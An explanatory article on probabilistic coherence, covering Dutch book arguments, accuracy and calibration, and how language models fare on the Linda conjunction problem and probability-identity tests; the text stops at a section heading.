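# Probabilistic coherence of language model judgements and whether its failures can be exploited

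## Probability rules, and how breaking them can cost money

A set of probabilities is coherent when a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Giving rain tomorrow a 70% chance and a dry day 30% is coherent, but giving each 60% is not, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. Coherence became a standard for degrees of belief through the work of Frank Ramsey (1926) and Bruno de Finetti (1937), who connected it to betting. Anyone who bets at incoherent probabilities can end up with a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Psychologists later used the same probability rules to catalogue the mistakes people make when judging how likely things are.

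Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that people consult large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on decisions that depend on a forecast, such as the chance of a natural disaster or an economic outcome. These people may trust that the forecasts come from a coherent picture of the world. Researchers can test whether they do without waiting to see what happens, because coherence depends only on how the answers fit together. Whether incoherent answers cost anyone money is a separate and harder question. Answering either question requires a few rules and some arithmetic.

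### The rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* starts from three axioms. A probability lies between 0 and 1. A claim that must be true has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The working rules follow from these axioms and the definition of conditional probability.

| Rule | In symbols | Example |
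|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | Rain 0.3, so no rain 0.7 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A), and at most P(B) | Rain 0.3, so rain with wind at most 0.3 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | Rain 0.3, wind 0.4, both 0.1, so at least one of them 0.6 |
| Conditional probability | P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A) | Rain 0.3, rain with wind 0.1, so wind given rain one third |
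| Law of total probability | P(X) = sum over every state z of P(z) × P(X given z) | Rain 0.3; a late train 0.5 in rain and 0.1 in the dry, so a late train 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22 |

Under the conjunction rule, which matters most in what follows, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. For example, rainy days divide into those with wind and those without. Because the two kinds don't overlap, their probabilities add up to the probability of rain, so neither can exceed it. More generally, a claim can never be more probable than something it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates this with George Eliot. Nobody should be more confident that she wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. People commonly judge "A and B" more probable than A alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

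The axioms only constrain how probabilities relate to each other, so assigning 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to a dry day is as coherent as assigning 0.3 and 0.7.

### From a probability to a price

Suppose a contract pays 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For someone who gives the event probability p, the expected payout is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. At that price she expects neither to gain nor to lose, whether she buys or sells, so p is her fair price. In Hájek's example, someone whose credence (degree of belief) that a coin will land heads is ½ values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents.

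A Dutch book is a set of bets, each of which a forecaster would accept at her own probabilities, that together lose her money whatever happens. The simplest needs only two contracts. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology describes someone who believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. She will pay 0.51 for a contract that pays 1 if the claim is true, and 0.51 for another that pays 1 if it is false. She spends 1.02 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.02 whether or not the claim is true.

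Breaking the conjunction rule is just as costly. Let A be a recession next year and B a cut in interest rates, and suppose a forecaster says P(A) = 0.20 and P(A and B) = 0.30. At those numbers she will sell the contract on A for 0.20 and buy the contract on "A and B" for 0.30. An opponent takes the other side of both trades. He pays 0.20, receives 0.30, and so has 0.10 in hand before the year begins. Then one of three things happens:

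| Outcome | A contract pays the opponent | "A and B" contract costs the opponent | Opponent's total, including the 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A happens without B | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| A does not happen | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The opponent can profit without any opinion about recessions, as long as he notices that the forecaster charges less for the whole than she pays for a part of it. Each trade looks fair to the forecaster, because its expected value is zero by her own probabilities, but the two together guarantee her a loss. That loss grows with the stakes, so ten contracts of each kind would earn the opponent at least 1.00. Arbitrage profit, the most an opponent can guarantee himself, therefore means little unless the size of the bets is fixed.

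Some violations take three contracts to exploit. Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 0.3 probability of winning, 0.3 of drawing, and 0.5 of winning or drawing. She buys the first two contracts for a total of 0.60 and sells the third for 0.50. She loses 0.10 whatever the result, because she collects 1 and pays out 1 if the team wins or draws, and no contract pays if it loses.

Under de Finetti's theorem, which covers every such case, someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities exactly when those probabilities are incoherent. The first half of this result, that breaking the axioms always makes a sure loss possible, is what philosophers usually call the Dutch book theorem. The converse, that obeying the axioms rules out such a loss, matters as much, because coherence would be no protection if a clever opponent could force a sure loss anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia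 of Philosophy credits the proof of the converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who published independently in 1955 and limited the opponent to finitely many bets.

The theorem can be pictured geometrically, an idea that Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) also trace to de Finetti in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. Each possible outcome is a pair of numbers, the first for A and the second for "A and B", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The recession example allows only (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). These are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent forecasts are the points inside it or on its edges, since each is a weighted average of the corners. The forecast (0.20, 0.30) lies outside. A straight line can separate any such point from the triangle, and the line's coefficients are the amounts the opponent should bet on each event. With dozens of related events, the triangle becomes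 a many-sided solid with too many dimensions to draw, but linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can still find the best bets. Andrews and Sarkar build their test of language models on this approach.

### Does a possible loss show a fault?

A forecaster with incoherent probabilities may never lose money, because she can decline to bet or may never meet an opponent who notices the opportunity. If the opponent in the recession example took the opposite side of both trades, the forecaster would be guaranteed a gain of 0.10. Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees a gain a Czech book, and asks why the prospect of a sure loss should count against incoherence when the prospect of a sure gain does not count in its favour. His answer is to let people accept bets they consider favourable as well as bets they consider fair. A coherent person can then also guarantee herself a gain when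 someone offers generous prices, but only an incoherent person can be exposed to a sure loss.

Another objection is that someone willing to accept each of several bets need not be willing to accept all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus. She might happily risk two dollars on either of two wagers but refuse to risk all four. Schwarz makes the same point about additivity, the axiom used in the football example. If the forecaster cares about the net outcome of all her trades, it is unclear why she should agree to the third when she can see that it would leave her with a net loss. Defenders sometimes answer by counting payoffs in utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person. This resolves the bus fare example, but it does not give Schwarz's forecaster a reason to accept the third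 trade.

Having a degree of belief also doesn't commit a person to betting at the matching odds. If she knows that a mathematical conjecture can be either proved or refuted, but has no idea which, a confidence of 0.5 seems reasonable. She may still know that 0.5 is a bad price at which to offer bets, because anyone who works out the answer can take money from her without risk.

The most common reply is that the problem is inconsistency, which the loss of money only reveals. Ramsey wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", and on Skyrms's reading the cunning bettor only illustrates this inconsistency vividly. The forecaster who values a recession at 0.20 and one particular kind of recession at 0.30 has given them conflicting values even if she never trades. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996),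 goes further and tries to locate the fault in the beliefs themselves. He suggests that believing P more strongly than "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality in much the same way as believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". On his account, incoherent beliefs would justify regarding a set of bets as fair when it cannot be.

According to the encyclopedia entry, the betting argument shows a defect in how a person evaluates options, provided her probabilities guide those evaluations in the usual way, but it takes a further argument to show that incoherent beliefs are irrational. Beliefs support a bet only in combination with preferences about money, so a faulty set of bets does not show that the beliefs alone are at fault. This assessment seems about right. The betting argument is strongest when someone must post prices, cannot refuse to trade, and faces a profit-maximising opponent, because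 posting coherent prices is then simply prudent.

A language model that gives a probability of 20% is usually not offering to trade at a price of 0.20. The profit a researcher computes from its answers measures how badly those answers conflict. The model, or a person relying on it, would lose money only by trading at those probabilities, in a market with fees and competing traders.

### A cost that needs no opponent

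Incoherence also worsens a forecaster's score, even when nobody accepts a bet. In 1950, Brier proposed grading a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean of these squares, and lower is better.

The forecaster who gives 0.6 to both an event and its negation will have a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 on the one that turns out true and 0.6² = 0.36 on the other, for an average score of 0.26. If she had given 0.5 to each, both squared errors would have been 0.25, and so would her score. The second forecast therefore has a lower, and so better, score whether or not the event happens, and she could have known this in advance.

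Predd and colleagues proved that this always happens. For any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible outcome, while no rival can do this to a coherent forecast. The recession forecaster is no exception:

| Outcome | Brier score of 0.20 and 0.30 | Brier score of 0.25 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.565 | 0.5625 |
| A happens without B | 0.365 | 0.3125 |
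| A does not happen | 0.065 | 0.0625 |

The rival forecast, (0.25, 0.25), is the point in the same triangle as before that is closest to (0.20, 0.30). Moving from outside a triangle to its nearest point brings you closer to every corner, and the Brier score grows with the distance between the forecast and the corner that stands for the actual outcome. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses this idea to measure incoherence without referring to bets. Under suitable conditions, each incoherent set of probabilities has exactly one nearest coherent set, and the distance between them is the size of the incoherence.

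The theorem holds for squared errors and for every other proper scoring rule, meaning a continuous rule under which a forecaster minimises her expected penalty only by announcing the probability she believes. Predd and colleagues check this condition for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6. Under the squared rule, her expected penalty is 0.24 if she announces 0.6 and 0.2425 if she announces 0.65. If the penalty is the absolute error instead, she expects 0.48 for announcing 0.6 and 0.47 for announcing 0.65. The theorem does not cover this rule because it rewards her for misreporting her belief.

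*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) recounts that de Finetti defined coherence both by bets and by squared penalties, and that the two definitions pick out the same sets of probabilities. The accuracy argument applies even to someone who refuses to bet. A critic can still ask why these scoring rules are the right measure of closeness to the truth, or why it is irrational to hold beliefs when some other set of beliefs is sure to score better.

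The theorem guarantees only that *some* coherent forecast does better, and the improvement may be tiny, like the 0.01 for the forecaster who said 0.6 and 0.6. Many other coherent forecasts do worse. For example, a forecast of 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.81 if the event happens.

### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Coherence therefore differs from accuracy, and both differ from calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Any of the three can fail while another holds. Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days, and each morning a forecaster gives one probability that it will rain and another that it will stay dry.

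Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry every day. Her probabilities are coherent but badly calibrated, since what she puts at 90% happens only half the time. Her average Brier score is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 0.5.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives a counterexample that can be set in the same town. Each morning, a forecaster gives the probability of rain as 1 or 0 and is always right. She always gives the probability of a dry day as 0.5. Her answers to each question are calibrated, because it always rains when she says 1, it never rains when she says 0, and half of all days are dry. However, her two probabilities sum to 1.5 before a wet day and 0.5 before a dry one, instead of 1, so she is incoherent every morning.

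A third forecaster always gives 0.8 to the outcome that will happen and 0.1 to the one that won't. Her Brier score of 0.025 is excellent, but she is incoherent because her probabilities sum to 0.9 instead of 1. An opponent could buy both contracts from her for 0.90 and collect 1. She is also not calibrated, because the events she puts at 80% always occur.

Kato proves that if a forecaster is calibrated on each question separately, her average answers must be coherent. In his example, both averages are 0.5. So a forecaster who on average rates "A and B" as more probable than A cannot be calibrated on both questions, and this can be shown without knowing the outcomes. The second forecaster also fails a stricter form of calibration, which groups days by both answers together, because the day never stays dry when her morning answers are 1 and 0.5. Coherence does not imply calibration, however.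 A predictor's answers can pass every coherence check and still be unrelated to the facts, so Kato interprets a pass as "not refuted", never as "calibrated".

### Which number is the model's probability?

It is fairly clear which probabilities to test in a human forecaster, but with a language model there are at least two candidates. The first is the probability the model assigns to an answer when generating text. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next. For a yes/no question, the probability of "yes" can be read off directly. For an answer several tokens long, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a conventional method that multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each computed given those before it. The second candidate is the model's stated probability, which is the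 number it writes when asked how likely the event is.

The stated number is itself generated text. When a model writes "95", it generates a 9 and then a 5, and each digit has its own probability and alternatives. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) argues that taking the written number at face value discards this information.

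*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence in its own answers to factual questions reflects more than the token probabilities of those answers. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google whose internal activity they could record and alter. When they copied the activity from the position just after a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case, the model's stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activity at that position also accounted for much variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not.

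The probabilities read from the first token of a model's answer and the probabilities it states can differ in coherence. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared the two on the same questions for one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied, and the model had to judge separately whether a given label was right and whether it was not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. Their sum was off by 0.293 on average for first-token probabilities and by 0.122 for stated ones. The first-token probabilities tended to sum to less than 1, and in 196 of the 480 pairs "no" was more probable than "yes" for both a statement and its negation. The stated probabilities summed to slightly more than 1.

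That does not make stated probabilities the better measure in general. Calibration studies disagree, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which measure does better can depend on the method of evaluation, even when the answers are identical. Li and colleagues conclude that a language model "has no single probability for an answer". A measured violation of the probability rules reflects both the model and how it was asked.

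## The Linda problem put to language models

The best-known test of the conjunction rule is about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

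Researchers have since given language models the same problem and many altered versions of it. The results are hard to interpret because many books and articles explain the problem, and a model trained on them may answer correctly about Linda without being able to apply the rule to other cases.

### What people answered

Participants in Tversky and Kahneman's main study ranked eight statements about Linda by probability. The researchers expected people to notice that "bank teller" appeared both alone and as part of a longer statement, and to apply the conjunction rule. Instead, 89% of undergraduates ranked the longer statement as more probable, as did 85% of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory. The researchers then tried "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule.

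| Task | Participants | Share putting the conjunction higher |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for a $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
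| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, a shortcut known as the representativeness heuristic. Linda doesn't seem much like a bank teller. "Feminist bank teller" fits her better, even though it describes a smaller group. Another 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and the average ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98. When 58 students were shown an argument from resemblance and a correct argument from the conjunction rule, 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing. One participant accepted that the rule was valid but said they had thought the question only asked for their opinion.

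A rival explanation is that people misread the question. Next to "bank teller and feminist", a bare "bank teller" can suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. The options would then describe separate groups, and choosing the feminist one would not be an error. This may explain part of the effect, since errors fell from 82% to 57% when the option said "whether or not" she was a feminist. But it doesn't fit Tversky and Kahneman's study of physicians, who ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. An average of 91% ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more likely than the untypical one alone. When asked how they had understood a single symptom, 60 of 62 said they had taken it to be one of several.

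*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) discusses the hypothesis that people understand "probability" or "and" differently from the experimenters. The betting version avoids the word "probable", and 56% still chose the conjunction. That is the worse bet however one reads "probable", because both bets pay $10 and only the bet on "bank teller" also wins if Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist. The evidence on whether real incentives help is mixed. The review cites one study in which money reduced the error and another in which neither money nor feedback did so unless the researchers simplified the problem.

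Asking for frequencies helped much more, although Tversky and Kahneman showed this with a health survey rather than with Linda. They asked students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the second group the higher percentage. When they instead asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, the error rate was 25%. It fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the combined group. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that thinking about individual people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. They also warn that they built their problems to elicit errors, so their percentages do not measure how often people make them in ordinary life. The same caution applies to language model tests that borrow their designs.

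### Early answers from models

Binz and Schulz (2023) used experiments from cognitive psychology to study GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Suri, Slater and colleagues studied its successor, GPT-3.5, in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023). They told the model to pretend to be an agent who could do anything, gave it a conjunction problem, and asked it to justify its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) lists conjunction errors among the human-like biases that Suri, Slater and colleagues found.

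Other work from 2023 suggested that chat models were making such mistakes less often. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found that ChatGPT made far fewer intuitive errors than earlier models. But their tasks were trick questions and short problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and they did not test the conjunction rule.

*What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023), a paper on fairness, reports trying the problem on ChatGPT with Linda renamed "Marta" and her age changed to 33. ChatGPT recognised the trick and, in response to a follow-up, explained the Linda problem as a textbook would. The paper does not treat this as a serious test, and it raises the question of whether the model was reasoning or had learned the right answer to this puzzle from people's writing. Changing the name and age does little to settle that, because the rest of the description still identifies the puzzle.

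### Changing the details

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tried to separate reasoning from familiarity on a larger scale. They say a model has token bias if its answers shift in a predictable direction when someone changes words that do not affect the logic. They wrote each problem in two versions and counted how often a model got only one of them right. A model that applied the rule and erred only by accident should err about equally often on both versions.

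In their first conjunction test, one version added a detail that fitted the story and the other added an irrelevant one. In one story, for instance, Michelle is hungry and her refrigerator is empty. The model must say whether it is likelier that she will buy food at the grocery store, or that she will do so because she found nothing to eat at home. In the second version, an unrelated reason replaces the fitting one. The nine models included the leading ones of early 2024, and these are the results for five of them on 400 pairs, with no special instructions:

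| Model | Wrong only with the fitting detail | Wrong only with the irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 160 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 357 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 360 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 241 | 17 |
| Mistral Large | 388 | 8 |

GPT-4o therefore broke the rule on at least 90% of the items with a fitting detail and on at most 10% of those with an irrelevant one. Telling it to think step by step reduced the 360 to 281. Showing it one solved example first reduced the number to 33, and showing it three reduced it to 1. So the model could apply the rule to new stories once it had seen what kind of problem it faced. But adding the step-by-step instruction to the three examples raised the number from 1 to 72.

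Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on superficial patterns. But a model that judged by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman think people do, would also be swayed by how well a detail fits the story, so it would produce the same results. *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models may pick up this representativeness heuristic from their training text.

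The paper's best-known comparison changed the name Linda to "Bob" in a solved example that the model read before answering a different problem. Of 500 problems, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, got 253 right only after reading the Linda example and 18 right only after reading the Bob example. For GPT-4o the counts were 14 and 18, which is no real difference, but they became 64 and 22 when it also had to reason step by step.

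These results are weaker evidence about the effect of the name than they seem, because the Bob example in the paper's appendix differs from the Linda example in other ways. Bob is an environmentalist, and the single statement about him, that he works for a renewable energy company, already fits him well. The correct answer also comes first in the Linda example but second in the Bob example, and most of the test problems, as the paper describes them, put it first. A model that copied the position of the example's answer would therefore do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, whether or not it remembered the Linda problem.

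A cleaner test changed only the name in the problem. One version asks whether, if Taylor Swift goes on tour in 2027, it is more likely that her first show will flop, or that it will flop but the tour will eventually sell over a million tickets. The other version replaces her with "Lauren". Without special instructions, seven of the nine models did significantly better with the unknown name. Of 100 items, GPT-4o got only the celebrity version wrong on 19 and only the unknown-person version wrong on 3. Across all the ways of prompting, however, only 19 of 54 comparisons were significant. Fame also makes the second half of the story more believable, so resemblance could again be responsible. *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that models reason better when meaningless labels replace the words that invite a bias, which fits the same explanation.

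Jiang and colleagues also tried telling the models that the question was a "Linda Problem". On a mixed set of 800 conjunction and syllogism problems, Mistral Large solved 533 with this hint that it had got wrong without it, and it still solved all those it had got right. Many of its errors evidently came from failing to recognise that the rule applied.

### Telling the puzzle from the rule

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a Linda problem altered so that the famous answer, "bank teller", is wrong. The description adds that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the options are that she is a bank teller (A) or that she is active in the feminist movement (B). Because the description states B, B has a probability of 1, and A cannot be more probable. A model that has only learned that "bank teller" is the answer will choose A.

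A model that judges by resemblance would pass this test, though, because Linda seems more like a feminist than a bank teller. A third item can catch both shortcuts. It uses the original description with the options "Linda is a feminist bank teller" (A) and "Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist" (B). Under the rule, the correct answer is B, because it covers everyone in A and possibly others. A model that judges by resemblance would tend to choose A, as would one that habitually picks the first and shorter option, which is usually the correct one in the famous version.

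| Item | Probability rule | Resemblance | Remembered position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: bank teller (A), or bank teller and feminist (B) | A | B | A |
| Feminism stated: bank teller (A), or feminist (B) | B | B | A |
| Reworded: feminist bank teller (A), or bank teller whether or not a feminist (B) | B | A | A |

A model that remembers the Linda problem can answer it correctly as easily as one that follows the conjunction rule. A real test based on the third item would still need many versions, with new people and jobs and with the options in both orders, because a guess is right half the time.

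The final answer also may not show how the model reached it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* illustrates what it calls "reasoning delirium" with a solution that o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, gave to the paper's altered Linda problem. o1's solution to a different altered puzzle had similar faults but still reached the right answer.

### Tests on new items in 2026

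Imperatrice and colleagues ran the most recent conjunction test between 30 September and 5 October 2026 on Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that makes fast decisions for other software. Jev chooses among the options it receives, giving each a probability of being the right choice, and does not write text. The researchers gave it the classic conjunction problem and an edited version with the same structure. In both, one option is that a person has a certain occupation, and the other is that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. They put each version to Jev 500 times, reversing the order of the options in half the trials.

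Jev was right all 500 times on the original and wrong all 500 times on the edited version. It was also sure of its mistake, giving the wrong option a probability of about 97%. (That figure describes the choice between the options and not the chance of either event, so it can't serve as a price for a bet.)

A single edited item might be unusually hard, so the researchers wrote 30 more, which varied in subject, language, grammar and how plausible the added detail was. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always wrong on nine of the items and always right on eleven. Repeating a question hundreds of times therefore added little, and the sample size is better thought of as 30 than as 15,000. Accuracy averaged 52% when the single event was listed first and 40% when the conjunction was. On two items, reversing the order took Jev from always wrong to always right.

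Familiarity with the original is an obvious explanation, but Imperatrice and colleagues say they have not shown that Jev memorised it. In the same study, Jev also solved three reworded trick questions every time, so rewording a well-known problem does not always make Jev fail.

The large reasoning models of 2026, which work through a problem before they answer, may do better than Jev, but no comparable test of them on new conjunction items seems to have appeared. The nearest evidence comes from counting letters. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted the r's in "raspberry", which the paper classes as memorisable, and the w's in the invented word "waspbewwy". Without reasoning, they were right 82% of the time on the first and 53% on the second. With extended reasoning, the figures were 100% and 97%. Reasoning nearly closed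 the gap, but counting letters is simpler because it is clear what the task is, whereas people and models often fail the Linda problem because they don't notice that the conjunction rule applies.

### Which explanation fits best?

Models may have picked up the human heuristic of judging by resemblance, but that can't fully explain their errors. Jiang and colleagues' results support the idea, since the models of 2024 went wrong mainly when the added detail suited the story. But Tversky and Kahneman designed Linda to make the conjunction as tempting as possible, so her problem should be among the hardest for a model that judged only by resemblance, and Jev never gets it wrong. Reversing the order of the two options also completely changed Jev's answers to some items, though it made no difference to Tversky and Kahneman's students.

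Those reversals are better evidence that models are sensitive to surface wording. Sensitivity to wording explains why a model can answer one item perfectly and fail badly on the next, but it does little to predict which items will go wrong. The resemblance account at least makes a prediction, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed it in all nine models.

The third reading, that capable models now mostly avoid the conjunction fallacy on textbook problems, is probably true but not very informative, because a correct answer to the original Linda problem is now almost no evidence of how a model will handle a new one.

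A mixture of these explanations seems to fit the evidence best. Models tend to favour details that suit the story, but recognising the puzzle, seeing a solved example or getting a hint can suppress that tendency. People are similar. They accept the rule in the abstract and follow it more often when the question makes the overlap between the groups obvious. Reasoning models may now supply that cue themselves. If so, they should pass new items like the third one above without any hint, which would be easy to test.

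## Testing models and people with probability identities

A model may answer the Linda problem correctly only because the problem is famous. Memory helps less with a long list of ordinary questions about weather and politics, where no single answer is right or wrong. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used such a list to ask models for the probabilities of one event, another event, and several combinations of the two. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that must give zero if the answers are coherent. Psychologists call these sums probabilistic identities.

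One probability identity, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, rearranges the disjunction rule. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5, cold 0.4, rain and cold 0.3, and rain or cold 0.7. Each number looks reasonable, but the left side equals −0.1, so no single distribution could have produced all four.

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, had already used such sums to study people. If a person's errors were purely random, they would raise some sums and lower others, and the average over many pairs of events would stay near zero. People's averages instead depend on how many terms a sum adds and how many it subtracts:

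| Sum that must equal zero | Terms added | Terms subtracted | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 2 | Close to zero |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2 | 1 | Above zero |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | 2 | 1 | Above zero |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 3 | 1 | About twice as far above zero |

A positive sum also means that anyone who trades at those probabilities is guaranteed to lose money, as in the football example. Since the error usually has the same sign, an opponent could guess which side to take before seeing the prices.

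### Four models and 24 pairs of events

Zhu and Griffiths used 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a randomly selected day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other half were political or economic, such as Europe growing poorer and European unemployment rising above 20% by 2025. For each pair, they asked for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A", and "A or B". They instructed the model to reply with only a number between 0 and 1, so it could not work through the problem in writing first.

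Zhu and Griffiths tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. At temperature 0, a model gives its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it picks answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. The researchers asked every question five times at temperature 1.

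All four models showed the same pattern as people. Their sums were near zero when the added and subtracted terms balanced, and rose as the surplus of added terms grew. The larger model in each family deviated less, though no model was coherent. Size may not explain the difference, because the models also differed in their training data and computing resources.

The models' repeated answers to the same question also varied in the way people's do, most when the average answer was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. The larger models varied less. Zhu and Griffiths count any such variation as inconsistency, since someone with no new information has no reason to change their estimate.

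The upside-down U is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because a bounded scale tends to produce that shape. Answers must lie between 0 and 1, so a set of answers with average m cannot have a variance above m(1 − m). This limit is 0.25 at an average of 0.5 but only 0.0475 at an average of 0.05. Almost any erratic forecaster's answers will therefore vary less near 0 and 1. Five repeats also give only a rough estimate of the variance.

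### Two theories of the human pattern

Costello and Watts think that people reason by the rules of probability, but with noise. To judge how often it rains, a person recalls some days and counts the rainy ones, but misreads each day with probability d. If the true share of rainy days is P, the average estimate is (1 − d)P + d(1 − P), or (1 − 2d)P + d. With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.26 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.74. Low probabilities rise because there are more dry days to misread as rainy than rainy days to misread as dry, and high ones fall for the opposite reason.

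Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull towards 0.5 as a sensible correction for having little evidence. Their example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls to knock coconuts off sticks. Someone who remembers only one throw, a successful one, would be rash to put her chance of success at 100%. She would do better to combine that memory with a prior, her earlier belief about such chances.

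The calculation goes as follows. The event has some probability θ (theta) in the person's underlying beliefs, but she can't look it up directly, so she recalls or imagines N cases and finds that the event happens in S of them. Her prior is a Beta(β, β) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. With β = 1 it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, turns this into a Beta(β + S, β + N − S) distribution, and she reports its mean:

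(S + β) / (N + 2β)

This is the same as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the cases she recalled. After one successful throw, with β = 1, she reports 2/3. Over many occasions S averages Nθ, so her average report is:

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

The formula multiplies θ by N/(N + 2β), which is less than 1, and then adds a constant, β/(N + 2β). Because the underlying probabilities are coherent, the θ parts cancel in any of the sums above. The constants cancel only if the sum adds as many terms as it subtracts. Otherwise, one constant remains for each surplus term.

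With N = 10 and β = 1, for instance, the average report is (10θ + 1)/12:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| B and not A | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.667 |

The underlying probabilities satisfy 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.70 = 0. For the reported probabilities, the sum is 0.500 + 0.250 − 0.667 = 0.083, which is the constant 1/12. A sum with two surplus terms is 0.167, twice as large, as in the human data.

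Costello and Watts's theory predicts the same values for these sums if d equals β/(N + 2β). In this example, someone who misreads one case in twelve gives the same average answers as someone who reads every case correctly and adds two imaginary ones.

Zhu and colleagues argue that people give up some coherence for accuracy, because the correction brings estimates from small samples closer to the truth on average. They accept that this leaves people open to exploitation, but think small inconsistencies may do little harm. Their argument is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues that, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast always scores better. The correction improves on raw counts from a few cases, but a coherent forecast could still improve on the corrected estimates.

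### How small samples produce the conjunction fallacy

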